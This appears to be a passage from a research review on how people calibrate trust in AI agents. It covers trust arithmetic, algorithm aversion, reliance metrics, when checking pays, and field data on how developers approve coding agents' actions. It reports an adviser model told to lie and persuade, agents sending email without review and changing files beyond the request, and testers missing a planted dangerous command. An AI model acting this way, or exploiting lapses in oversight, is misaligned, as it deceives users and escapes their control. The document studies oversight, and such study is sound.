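| 36% | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.94 |
| 0% | 1.00 |

Two colleagues can use the same agent for the same work and trust it to different degrees. One reruns the code and finds every error, while the other reads only the summaries and finds one error in five. The first colleague's trust ends up at 0.75 and the second's at 0.94. Both have responded consistently to what they saw, and more experience won't bring them together, because the second keeps missing most of the errors.

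For any reliability r, the tipping point is ws / (r × wf + (1 − r) × ws). If people gave failures and successes equal weight, this would be 100 per cent, and anyone who missed even a few failures would trust the agent too much. Giving failures extra weight partly makes up for the ones people miss, so it may be useful at work even if it looks like a bias in an experiment with full feedback. But it does not help users identify which results are wrong. The 36 per cent figure depends on the invented weights and on treating a trust score of 0.90 as an expectation that the agent will be right nine times in ten.

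### Algorithm aversion and its critics

For years, the best-known claim in this field was that people give up on machines after mistakes they would forgive in a human. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this tendency in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) and tested it in five studies. In the first, 361 people played the role of a business school admissions officer and predicted how well real students had done. A statistical model built from the same kind of information also made predictions.

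Some participants first saw 15 of the model's predictions alongside the true results. A second group made 15 predictions of their own and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would decide a bonus of up to $10. The model was more accurate, so choosing it would have earned people in every group more on average, but those who had seen its predictions and the results were less likely to choose it.

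The same thing happened when people chose between the model's predictions and another participant's, and again when 1,036 people online ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task in which people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Seeing the model make mistakes lowered confidence in it every time researchers tested this, while seeing a human make mistakes lowered confidence in the human in only one of four studies.

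The original results had some weaknesses. Dietvorst and colleagues ran the large online study partly because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results. In a smaller version with 410 people, those who had seen the model beat their own predictions were not significantly less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform. The model for students also missed by about 22 percentile points on average, so people who expected a sophisticated model to do better had good reason to lower their opinion of it. They still had no good reason to prefer their own predictions, which missed by about 27 points.

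Dietvorst's later work changed the explanation for algorithm aversion. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes his research on diminishing sensitivity to error. People care a lot about the difference between a perfect answer and a near miss, but much less about the difference between a bad miss and a worse one. They may therefore choose the method that seems more likely to be exactly right, even if it is worse on average. This could lead them to reject an algorithm without disliking algorithms. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the original team of Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its answers, even slightly.

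Most other replies address whether people prefer humans to AI in general. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found only a small average aversion to AI (0.21 standard deviations). The aversion varied with the setting, was changing quickly and often came from how researchers had designed their studies. MIT Sloan describes another analysis, of more than 160 studies, in which people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than a human and the task did not call for personal treatment. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), people who judged answers to economic questions did not systematically favour those from humans.

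These results weaken the idea that people generally dislike algorithms, but the original claim was about how people react after seeing a machine fail. *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021) tests that claim more directly. Participants received investment advice over several days from either a human expert or an algorithm. A measure of how far they adopted the advice started at 56 per cent for the human and 58 per cent for the algorithm. By the seventh day, the algorithm was 16 percentage points ahead. Then the advice failed, and adoption fell to 56 per cent for the human and 54 per cent for the algorithm.

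Trust in the algorithm fell further because it started higher, but it did not end up meaningfully lower than trust in the human, and it recovered at least as well over the next few days. The participants were online workers, who may be more comfortable with technology than most people. Overall, the evidence that failures damage trust in machines is much stronger than the evidence that people hold machines to a harsher standard than humans.

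### Why trust in AI teammates tends to fall

In *AI-teaming*, a review of research on human-AI teams, Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024) concluded that trust in AI teammates tends to decline over time because people overestimate them at first. In all-human teams, trust tends to grow.

If people do start out expecting too much, a decline is an improvement because it brings their trust closer to the agent's reliability. But falling trust doesn't prove that it began too high. In the invented example, the user's trust starts at 0.80, which is already too low for an agent that is right 90 per cent of the time, and it still falls to 0.75 if the user notices every failure. To tell a correction from an overreaction, researchers need to measure the agent's reliability as well as people's trust.

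Some AI teammates in this research may also have lost people's trust because they were poor at teamwork. Schmutz and colleagues cite work in which adding an AI made coordination and communication worse, so some of the decline in trust may not occur with the more capable agents of 2026.

### From one kind of task to another

An analyst who has watched an agent tidy 50 spreadsheets may then ask it to forecast sales, a task on which it has no track record. Biswas and colleagues designed an experiment to find out what people assume in this situation. Their assistant was right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel and 90 per cent on pictures, and participants did the tasks in different orders.

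Participants carried their impression of the assistant from one task to the next. For every ten points higher they rated its accuracy at the end of one task, they rated it three to four points higher at the start of the next, before seeing it do any of the new work. They adjusted somewhat for the type of task, expecting more of the assistant on travel and pictures than on grammar. The assistant's actual accuracy on the previous task had no separate effect once the analysis accounted for participants' impression of it. People who miss failures on one task may therefore carry unearned trust into the next.

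Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over of trust between tasks as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since the same system did all three, and people could reasonably think that an assistant that kept failing at grammar was badly made. How much trust they should carry over depends on how well an agent's skill at one task predicts its skill at another, which is hard to know for current AI agents without testing.

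People seem to judge some tasks separately when deciding how far to trust an agent. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an AI agent that can work with files and send messages, for five everyday tasks. Average trust was between 3.80 and 3.95 out of 5 for finding a deadline, comparing internships, planning a schedule and checking coursework, but only 3.10 for writing and sending an email to a professor. The students rated their wish for the agent to ask before acting at 4.65 for the email and no higher than 2.85 for any other task.

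The students also thought the agent had done the email less well than the other jobs, which may explain some of the drop. But all 20 complained that it had sent the message without letting them check it first, including one who admitted telling it to send the email. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people carry their view of an agent's competence from task to task, but decide separately how much freedom to give it for each kind of action. This would reconcile the two studies, but it is still a guess based on 20 students and one email task. It also fits the distinction between ability and integrity, since respecting a user's limits is closer to integrity.

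### What a model update does to a track record

Guo and Yang's formula assumes that a machine's ability doesn't change. But an AI agent's ability can change overnight when its maker replaces the underlying model, while its name and appearance stay the same. There is little direct evidence on how people respond, but the formula shows what would happen to their trust if they kept counting successes and failures as before.

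After 100 tasks with an agent that is right 90 per cent of the time, the careful user in the invented example has noticed all ten failures, so a is 98, b is 32 and trust is 0.75. An update then makes the agent right 99 per cent of the time. After another 100 tasks with one failure, the user's trust has risen only to 0.85. A new colleague who started with the updated agent, at a = 8 and b = 2, would be at 0.96 after the same 100 tasks. The experienced user has seen twice as much of the agent's work but has a less accurate view of it, because half of that work was done before the update.

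An update can also make an agent worse at some tasks. Suppose a less careful user has noticed only two of the ten failures, and their trust has reached 0.93. An update then lowers the agent's reliability to 70 per cent. Even if the user notices all six failures in the next 20 tasks, their trust falls only to 0.82.

After an update, a user could keep the same level of trust but let new results change it faster, for example by dividing both a and b by ten. The careful user would still start at 0.75, but would reach 0.95 after 100 tasks with the improved agent. Discarding the old record would waste evidence, because a new version usually has something in common with the old one.

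We don't know whether people do anything like this. Biswas and colleagues cite research in which a poor result from one algorithm made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. If distrust can spread that far, it will probably also pass from one version of an agent to the next. Users can adjust only if they know the agent has been updated, and those who don't will probably mistake a sudden run of errors for bad luck.

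## How to measure whether reliance matches reliability

A user can know exactly how often an agent is right and still accept the wrong results. Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks and gets 80 right. Its user accepts 66 of the 80 right results and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. The user's acceptance rate matches the agent's 80 per cent accuracy, so the user appears perfectly calibrated despite accepting 70 per cent of the wrong results (over-reliance) and rejecting 17.5 per cent of the right ones (under-reliance).

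### Why an average is not enough

The table compares this user with three others who work with the same agent. A decision is correct if the user accepts a right result or rejects a wrong one.

| User | Results accepted | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user in the example | 80 | 70% | 17.5% | 72 |
| Accepts 80 results at random (average) | 80 | 80% | 20% | 68 |
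| Accepts everything | 100 | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| Recognises every error | 80 | 0% | 0% | 100 |

Three of these users accept the same number of results, although one never makes a mistake and another chooses at random. The user in the example does only slightly better than chance and makes fewer correct decisions than someone who accepts everything. But the user in the example still does better overall if accepting a wrong result does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

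A user therefore has to judge both how often to accept the agent's work and which pieces to accept. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures the loss from each failure separately. The method starts with the score of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information as the real person. It then requires the ideal decision-maker to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did. Any drop in the ideal score is the loss from relying too much or too little. If the real person scores lower still, the rest of the loss comes from following the AI on the wrong cases and is called discrimination loss. In the example above, accepting 80 results causes no loss in itself, because a user with enough information could have picked the right 80. All 28 mistakes come from misjudging which results to accept.

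They applied this method to an earlier experiment in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had suspected that the AI's explanations made people over-rely on it. The new analysis showed that people did follow the AI too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust it less would have helped little. The main calculation probably overestimates this loss, because its ideal decision-maker knows more about each question than any real person could. A more cautious calculation led to the same conclusions.

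The distinction also explains an odd pattern in earlier research. People working with an AI often do better than they would alone but worse than the AI would alone, which suggests they should follow it more. Yet most of their mistakes come from accepting its wrong advice, which looks like over-reliance. Both can be true. In the table, the user who accepts everything has the worst possible over-reliance score but still makes more correct decisions than the user in the example.

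### Measures used in experiments

Suppose someone answers 100 two-option questions, then sees the AI's answers and can revise their own. The person's first answers differ from the AI's on 40 questions. The AI is right on 25 of these, and the person is right on the other 15. The person switches to the AI's answer on 20 of the 25 and on 9 of the 15, and keeps every answer that the AI agrees with. The measures below follow the formulas in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023).

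| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the AI's, out of all answers | 89 of 100 (89%) |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer, out of all disagreements | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to the AI's answer, when the person was wrong and the AI right | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Relative self-reliance | Refusals to switch, when the person was right and the AI wrong | 6 of 15 (40%) |

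The agreement fraction is high mainly because the person and the AI had already given the same answer to 60 questions. The switch fraction excludes those questions but counts good and bad switches alike. Only relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance show that this person is good at taking correct advice but poor at resisting wrong advice.

For numerical estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice:

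weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If a manager expects 100 employees to leave, sees an AI forecast of 200 and settles on 150, the weight of advice is 0.5, because the manager moved halfway to the forecast. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that weight of advice and switch fraction only describe what people do, not whether they should. A weight of 0.5 is too high if the forecast is badly wrong and too low if it is exactly right.

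Studies define over-reliance in different ways. A person may give a wrong answer, see the AI give the same wrong answer and keep it. Ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed counted this as over-reliance. Another ten used relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, which exclude this case because the advice didn't change the person's answer. Two studies can therefore report very different rates of over-reliance for people who behaved in the same way.

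These measures also assume that the person always gives an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people are less willing to admit ignorance after seeing AI advice, even when the advice is wrong and they are paid for accuracy. Someone who would have left a question blank may give a confident wrong answer, and the switch fraction does not count this change.

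### What the measures miss when an agent acts over many steps

When an analyst hands over a whole notebook, there is no first answer, so researchers cannot calculate the switch fraction, the weight of advice, relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance. They could ask the analyst to do the job before the agent does, but then there would be no reason to delegate it. Each measure has other problems too:

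- **Agreement fraction:** Accepting a notebook counts as one decision, though the agent may have taken 20 steps to produce it. If each step is right 98 per cent of the time and errors are independent, all 20 are right only 67 per cent of the time (0.98 multiplied by itself 20 times). A user could accept 98 per cent of the steps, matching the agent's reliability on each one, and still often end up with a faulty notebook.
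- **Switch fraction:** A user may stop an agent halfway, correct an assumption and let it carry on. This is neither switching to the agent's answer nor refusing to.
- **Weight of advice:** The formula needs numbers, and an agent's work may be an email to a client or a change to a shared folder.
- **Relative AI reliance:** This measure rewards people for taking help they needed, but nobody knows which parts of the notebook the analyst would have got wrong alone.
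- **Relative self-reliance:** A user can catch an agent's error without knowing the right answer, for example by noticing that the data lack the column the agent claims to predict. The measure also treats all errors alike, although a user can easily fix a mislabelled chart and may never recover a deleted file.

Over-reliance can be measured as the share of wrong work that users accept, and under-reliance as the share of right work they reject. These measures carry over to agents better than the others do, but researchers have to know which pieces of work are wrong. They could plant errors at known steps, then record whether the user notices and, if so, how much more work the agent has done by then.

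### When checking pays

The amount of checking people do seems an obvious sign of how much they trust an agent. But checking takes time, and sometimes it costs more than it saves. Four quantities determine whether a check is worthwhile:

- r is the agent's reliability on this kind of task.
- d is the chance that a check catches an error, if there is one.
- L is the loss from an error that the user misses.
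- c is the cost of the check.

If the user doesn't check, the expected loss is (1 − r) × L. If the user does check, the cost is c plus the expected loss from errors that slip through, (1 − r) × (1 − d) × L. Subtracting one from the other shows that checking pays when

(1 − r) × d × L > c

This assumes that a check never raises a false alarm and that catching an error avoids the whole loss. Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches 80 per cent of errors. The table shows the average time each check saves when a missed error causes an hour of rework, and when one causes 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours.

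| Loss from a missed error | Agent's reliability | Average saving from a check | Worth two minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 0.95 | 2.4 minutes | Yes |
| 60 minutes | 0.97 | 1.4 minutes | No |
| 2,000 minutes | 0.95 | 80 minutes | Yes |
| 2,000 minutes | 0.97 | 48 minutes | Yes |

For the smaller loss, checking is worthwhile until the agent is right about 95.8 per cent of the time; for the larger loss, that threshold rises to almost 99.9 per cent.

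A sensible user also checks selectively. Suppose six in every seven jobs are routine and the agent gets 99 per cent of them right, while the seventh involves missing data and the agent gets 85 per cent of those right. Its overall reliability is 97 per cent. If an error would waste an hour, a check saves an average of about half a minute on a routine job and about seven minutes on a job with missing data. The best policy is to check only the one job in seven that involves missing data.

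Whether checking is worthwhile depends as much on the user's skill as on the agent's. If a novice's two-minute check catches only 10 per cent of errors and each missed error wastes an hour, checking saves time only if the agent is right less than two-thirds of the time. The designer in Ma and colleagues' study who kept reading output she couldn't judge may have been spending time for almost no protection. Accepting whatever an agent produces is still risky for novices, so they may need a better kind of check, such as asking an expert, or may do better not to delegate the job.

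A check can also teach the user how reliable the agent is, a benefit the formula leaves out. This makes early checks more valuable than later ones, but only if the result could change what the user does next. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) calculates the best policy for 74 invented situations in which a decision-maker could pay to test a partner's work. The situations were designed to test AI models, but the arithmetic is the same for people. Skipping the test was best in 32 of the 74. In 17 situations, testing would not have reduced later costs even if it had been free.

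A rational person may therefore leave most of an agent's work unchecked, so a low rate of checking does not prove that someone trusts the agent too much. Records of how often people approve an agent's actions at work have the same limitation unless they also show how often the agent was wrong and how much harm its errors caused.

### Assistants that are consistently wrong

Researchers usually test calibration by making a system more or less trustworthy and measuring how much people rely on it (*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, 2026). Jones, Wong and colleagues used an extreme version of this approach in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), with assistants that were always right, right half the time or always wrong.

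Participants first answered 30 questions with two options each, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One question was which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forwards (it moves forwards). The questions were hard, and participants got only about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered each one again after discussing it.

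In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5. The researchers gave it an answer to defend in each conversation, told it to persuade the participant, allowed it to lie and encouraged it to build rapport. Participants knew only that they were talking to "an advisor" who might not always be correct. The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched.

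The 123 students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after every conversation, but the 128 in the second did not. In both experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had felt unsure about, and the assistant answered it correctly for about half of the participants. A third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. Its fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant's answer was always wrong. The table shows how many participants switched to the assistant's answer on the fifth question.

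| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Unsure, with feedback | Unsure, no feedback | Confident and right, with feedback | Confident and right, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

With feedback, people relied much less on an assistant that had always been wrong than on one that had always been right. Without feedback, the track record made no significant difference, even though the confident participants were giving up correct answers.

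Feedback did not make people as cautious as the assistant's record justified. On a question with two options, an assistant that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because people can choose the other answer. Unsure participants who had watched the assistant fail four times still followed it 61 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent if they had been guessing, even though they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

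These percentages are a poor guide to how often people accept an ordinary agent's mistakes, because faulty agents do not usually argue for wrong answers deliberately. Participants also had no financial reason to be accurate and had good reason to doubt their own intuition on such questions. The sessions were short, and participants had only four conversations to judge the assistant.

In part of the third experiment, some participants had no conversation with the assistant and saw only a one-line message claiming that a particular answer was correct. Far fewer of them switched answers than participants who had a conversation. Without feedback, 19 per cent switched after four right hints and 16 per cent after four wrong ones. With feedback, 25 per cent and 6 per cent did. Arguing made the assistant much more persuasive, but reliance followed accuracy only when people had feedback, whether or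 not the assistant argued. The need for feedback is therefore more likely than the high rates of persuasion to apply to ordinary agents.

People without feedback resisted some false claims. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, they accepted the assistant's answer in 81 per cent of disagreements when it argued for the right answer and 48 per cent when it argued for the wrong one. But catching individual errors did not make them more sceptical of the assistant in the fifth conversation. Perhaps they were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

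A fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Both had to argue for whichever answer the researchers gave them, and all participants received feedback. On the fifth question, the AI persuaded 90 per cent of people after a perfect record and 55 per cent after a mixed one. Human advisers persuaded 51 and 45 per cent, not a significant difference. The AI was already more persuasive on the first question, winning 83 per cent of disagreements compared with 50 per cent for humans. This may reflect the quality of its arguments more than trust in machines, as its messages were about four times as long and the human advisers often knew little about the subject.

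### Other tests of whether reliance follows accuracy

Several other experiments suggest that people learn from feedback, at least when they can see a pattern in the errors. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier research in which people's trust rose as they used systems that were at least 70 per cent accurate and fell as they used less accurate ones. Trust moved in the right direction on average, but this doesn't show whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones.

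*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can learn what an AI's confidence scores mean. The study showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots and how confident it was. Participants had to say whether the AI was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so they could succeed only by learning what the confidence scores meant. The AI was right half the time throughout, and participants saw the outcome after each of 50 trials.

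When the AI showed its confidence on an ordinary scale, people at first accepted 72 per cent of its right answers and 48 per cent of its wrong ones. By the last ten trials they accepted 90 per cent of the right answers and 18 per cent of the wrong ones. Their overall acceptance rate fell only from 60 to 54 per cent, so that figure alone would have hidden almost everything they learned. People also learned to correct for an overconfident AI, cutting their acceptance of its wrong answers from 62 to 19 per cent. They struggled when the scale was reversed, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, and 44 per cent of that group failed to learn the pattern.

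The confidence scores in this experiment were unusually informative. Someone who used them perfectly could have judged the AI correctly 97 per cent of the time. A finished notebook or a fluent summary is rarely as informative.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants reasoning problems that tend to prompt a quick wrong answer, along with an optional AI assistant. Hidden instructions made the assistant right on some problems and wrong on others. Across three experiments with 1,372 people, participants consulted it on more than half of the problems. In the first experiment, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people working alone when the AI was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Kyle Orland reports in Ars Technica (*"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*) that participants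 in the same research accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2 per cent of the time. Accuracy probably fell by much less than this because some of those people would have got the problem wrong anyway.

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants earned money for each correct answer and got feedback on each problem, but wrong AI answers still lowered their accuracy. Feedback can show people how often an AI is wrong, but it is less useful for spotting the next wrong answer if that answer looks just like a right one.

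As people's trust in an AI rises, they may accept more of its advice, good and bad alike, rather than choose better between the two. In *Adjust for Trust* (2026), Srinivasan and Thomason asked doctors to diagnose 30 patients with help from a simulated AI that was right 71 per cent of the time. The doctors learned the correct diagnosis after each case and rated their trust in the AI. When their trust was high, they accepted 26 per cent of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 per cent when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 per cent of its right diagnoses, compared with 40 per cent otherwise.

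## How closely people check agents at work

In an experiment, researchers can plant errors and count how many of them people catch. Records from real work seldom show which of an agent's actions were wrong, but they show how people work with agents over months, with their own files and deadlines. The most detailed records come from coding agents, because many send permission prompts, which are requests for approval before the agent runs a command or changes a file.

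### More auto-approval and more interruption

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's AI, Claude, including sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions switched off manual approval completely in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent.

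More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, which ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step, so they can refuse a bad one and rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and interrupt when something goes wrong. If this interpretation is right, people who approve fewer steps may be supervising just as well.

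Anthropic also acknowledges other explanations. Everyone started with manual approval, so some of the rise may come from people changing a setting they never liked. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input regardless of how closely people watch the agent. The data cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had run about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing than most to hand over control from the start.

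Users' reasons for interrupting only partly support the monitoring explanation. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself classified, 32 per cent involved users supplying missing technical context or corrections. This is the only group that clearly includes people who had noticed a mistake. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 14 per cent, users either had enough help already or wanted to do the next step themselves.

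Developers also give mixed accounts of their own habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. In the survey, 69.2 per cent said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, but 40.2 per cent said they let agents run with little active monitoring. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they rarely watched agents in real time. These developers mostly gave agents small, quick jobs, so they had less reason to watch.

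Some experienced users probably watch for problems, but the usage data can't show how many they miss. A user who interrupts 9 per cent of turns could be catching nearly every serious mistake or very few.

Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from stepping in 5.4 times per session to 3.3 times, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is what we would expect if they were adjusting how closely they checked the agent to how reliable it was. However, Claude judged which tasks succeeded, and Anthropic's staff know the product unusually well.

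### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a more direct test of whether people catch dangerous actions. A research firm had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

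Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Someone who approves a command that would wipe a borrowed test machine might well stop if the files were theirs. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent is between different groups of testers. Those who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been hasty from the start.

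Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It was comparing people with its own automatic check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and it used the findings to justify making that check the default. Simon Willison, a programmer who comments on AI tools, agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but pointed out that the automatic check still missed 11 per cent. Researchers with no commercial interest in the result need to replicate the exact figure for human testers.

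Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. Serious harm can therefore occur in real work despite manual approval. The gap doesn't show that manual approval is worse than the automatic check, because users had chosen their own settings and flagged sessions are not typical.

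In ordinary use, people rejected 3 per cent of permission prompts but 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Anthropic takes the low figure as a sign that many users approve commands by reflex. But if nearly all commands are harmless, even a perfect reviewer would reject very few. People may also reject a sound plan because they want a different approach. Approvals of the planted command are better evidence of inattention, because everyone should have rejected it.

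By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without a permission prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. In August, the automatic check began replacing step-by-step approval as the default for new sessions on individual and team plans.

### Why attention wears down

People pay less attention to a security warning the more often they see it, an effect called habituation. Salerno and colleagues connect this older finding with agents' permission prompts, which look alike and usually have the same harmless result. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but said the requests were all similar and "after that, I stopped caring". Another said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

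Rare failures make the problem worse, because an agent's errors can be harder to catch when it makes fewer of them. If one command in 500 is dangerous, a user who reads every prompt will read 499 harmless ones for each dangerous one, and each harmless one gives them another reason to expect the next to be safe. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reviews decades of research in which people monitored automation less as it proved reliable. In the 1980s, Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that people who only supervise a machine lose the practice they need to step in when it fails.

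People's alertness after an agent fails may fade quickly. In a laboratory study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers who had just seen an agent fail visibly went on to fix 12 of 24 hidden defects in the next task. In a second group, where one successful task came in between, the programmers fixed only 1 of 11. That group had only six people, so the result is suggestive at best.

People also approve an agent's requests because they are tired or late. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 per cent skimmed them and 20.6 per cent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee who had three hours to deliver said, "I'm not going to read anything."

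Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust. Anthropic described the gradual rise in auto-approval as a steady build-up of trust, but its records would look much the same if people were approving actions just because they were worn out. Trust and fatigue probably both play a part, since 31.8 per cent of those surveyed said they watch an agent less closely once it has proved reliable.

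*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not tell users what they needed to know, so even an alert user might not have been able to judge it. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

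### Checks that miss the error

People who check an agent's work can still check the wrong thing. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a defect that the built-in tests did not catch. Participants knew those tests covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run their own examples or question the agent.

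They failed to fix the defect in 43 of the 71 tasks with usable results. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

| How far people got | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did at least one check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
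| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects by other routes, making 28 in all. The biggest drop was from tasks where people did some kind of check to tasks where they did a relevant one. In one task, for example, the agent had to total a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not. In five tasks, people produced evidence of the defect but did not realise what it meant.

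After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done. The share of defects they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 per cent, although they were no more likely to do extra checks. Their checks were better targeted, perhaps because of the feedback, practice or both. Their confidence hardly changed.

Beginners in Python fixed 17 per cent of the defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to how many defects people fixed. This fits poorly with Anthropic's suggestion that experienced users may interrupt more because they have developed better instincts about when to step in. Using agents a lot may not teach people to find errors that nobody points out to them.

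Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, compared what 15 professional engineers said about security with what they did. Most did not fully trust AI with security-sensitive code. Fourteen then did a coding task with an AI assistant. None mentioned security in their first prompt, and only two caught security flaws that the task had not pointed out. One of the two engineers noticed that the assistant's code took each user's identity from the web request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The exercise was low-stakes, though, and one engineer admitted he would not have been satisfied with the same result in his real job.

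### Reviewing code but not actions

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how closely they check the code agents write and the actions agents take. About half (105) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of these, 61 per cent still often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the less careful reviewers. The difference was not significant.

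Across the seven kinds of action in the survey, the share of developers who often approved requests without careful checking ranged from 21 per cent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 per cent for access to the internet or outside services. A quick approval can be reasonable if the action is familiar and low-risk, and the survey did not measure whether any of these actions caused harm.

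Code may get more attention because it is easier to check. Developers can reread a list of changes when they have time, but a permission prompt interrupts other work and requires them to predict what an action will do. Developers who inspected these lists were also less likely to approve several kinds of risky action without close review.

Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers check agents more closely. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70 per cent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, but the survey can't show what caused it.

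Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. When developers stepped in, it was usually because the agent had misunderstood the task (65 per cent), chosen a poor approach (54 per cent) or changed more than they had asked for (51 per cent). Only 34 per cent named a risky command as a reason. Someone who watches an agent mainly to keep it on task may not notice a dangerous step in a sensible plan.

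All these answers are self-reports from volunteers. Wu and colleagues also discarded about two-thirds of the 583 submissions, many because people had completed the survey too quickly.

### Rules of thumb

Nobody can read everything a fast agent produces, so developers look for signs that are quicker to check. Dhanorkar and colleagues found four rules of thumb for this in their interviews with 17 developers. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the interviews took place in summer 2025, so the rules may be less common elsewhere or with newer agents.

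Some developers discussed the approach with the agent beforehand and, if the plan looked good, assumed the agent had followed it. One said, "I don't care what it does in between." This focuses their effort on the stage when changes are easy to make, but it fails if the agent departs from the plan. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who asked an agent to change one project in a shared workspace and found that it had changed others as well.

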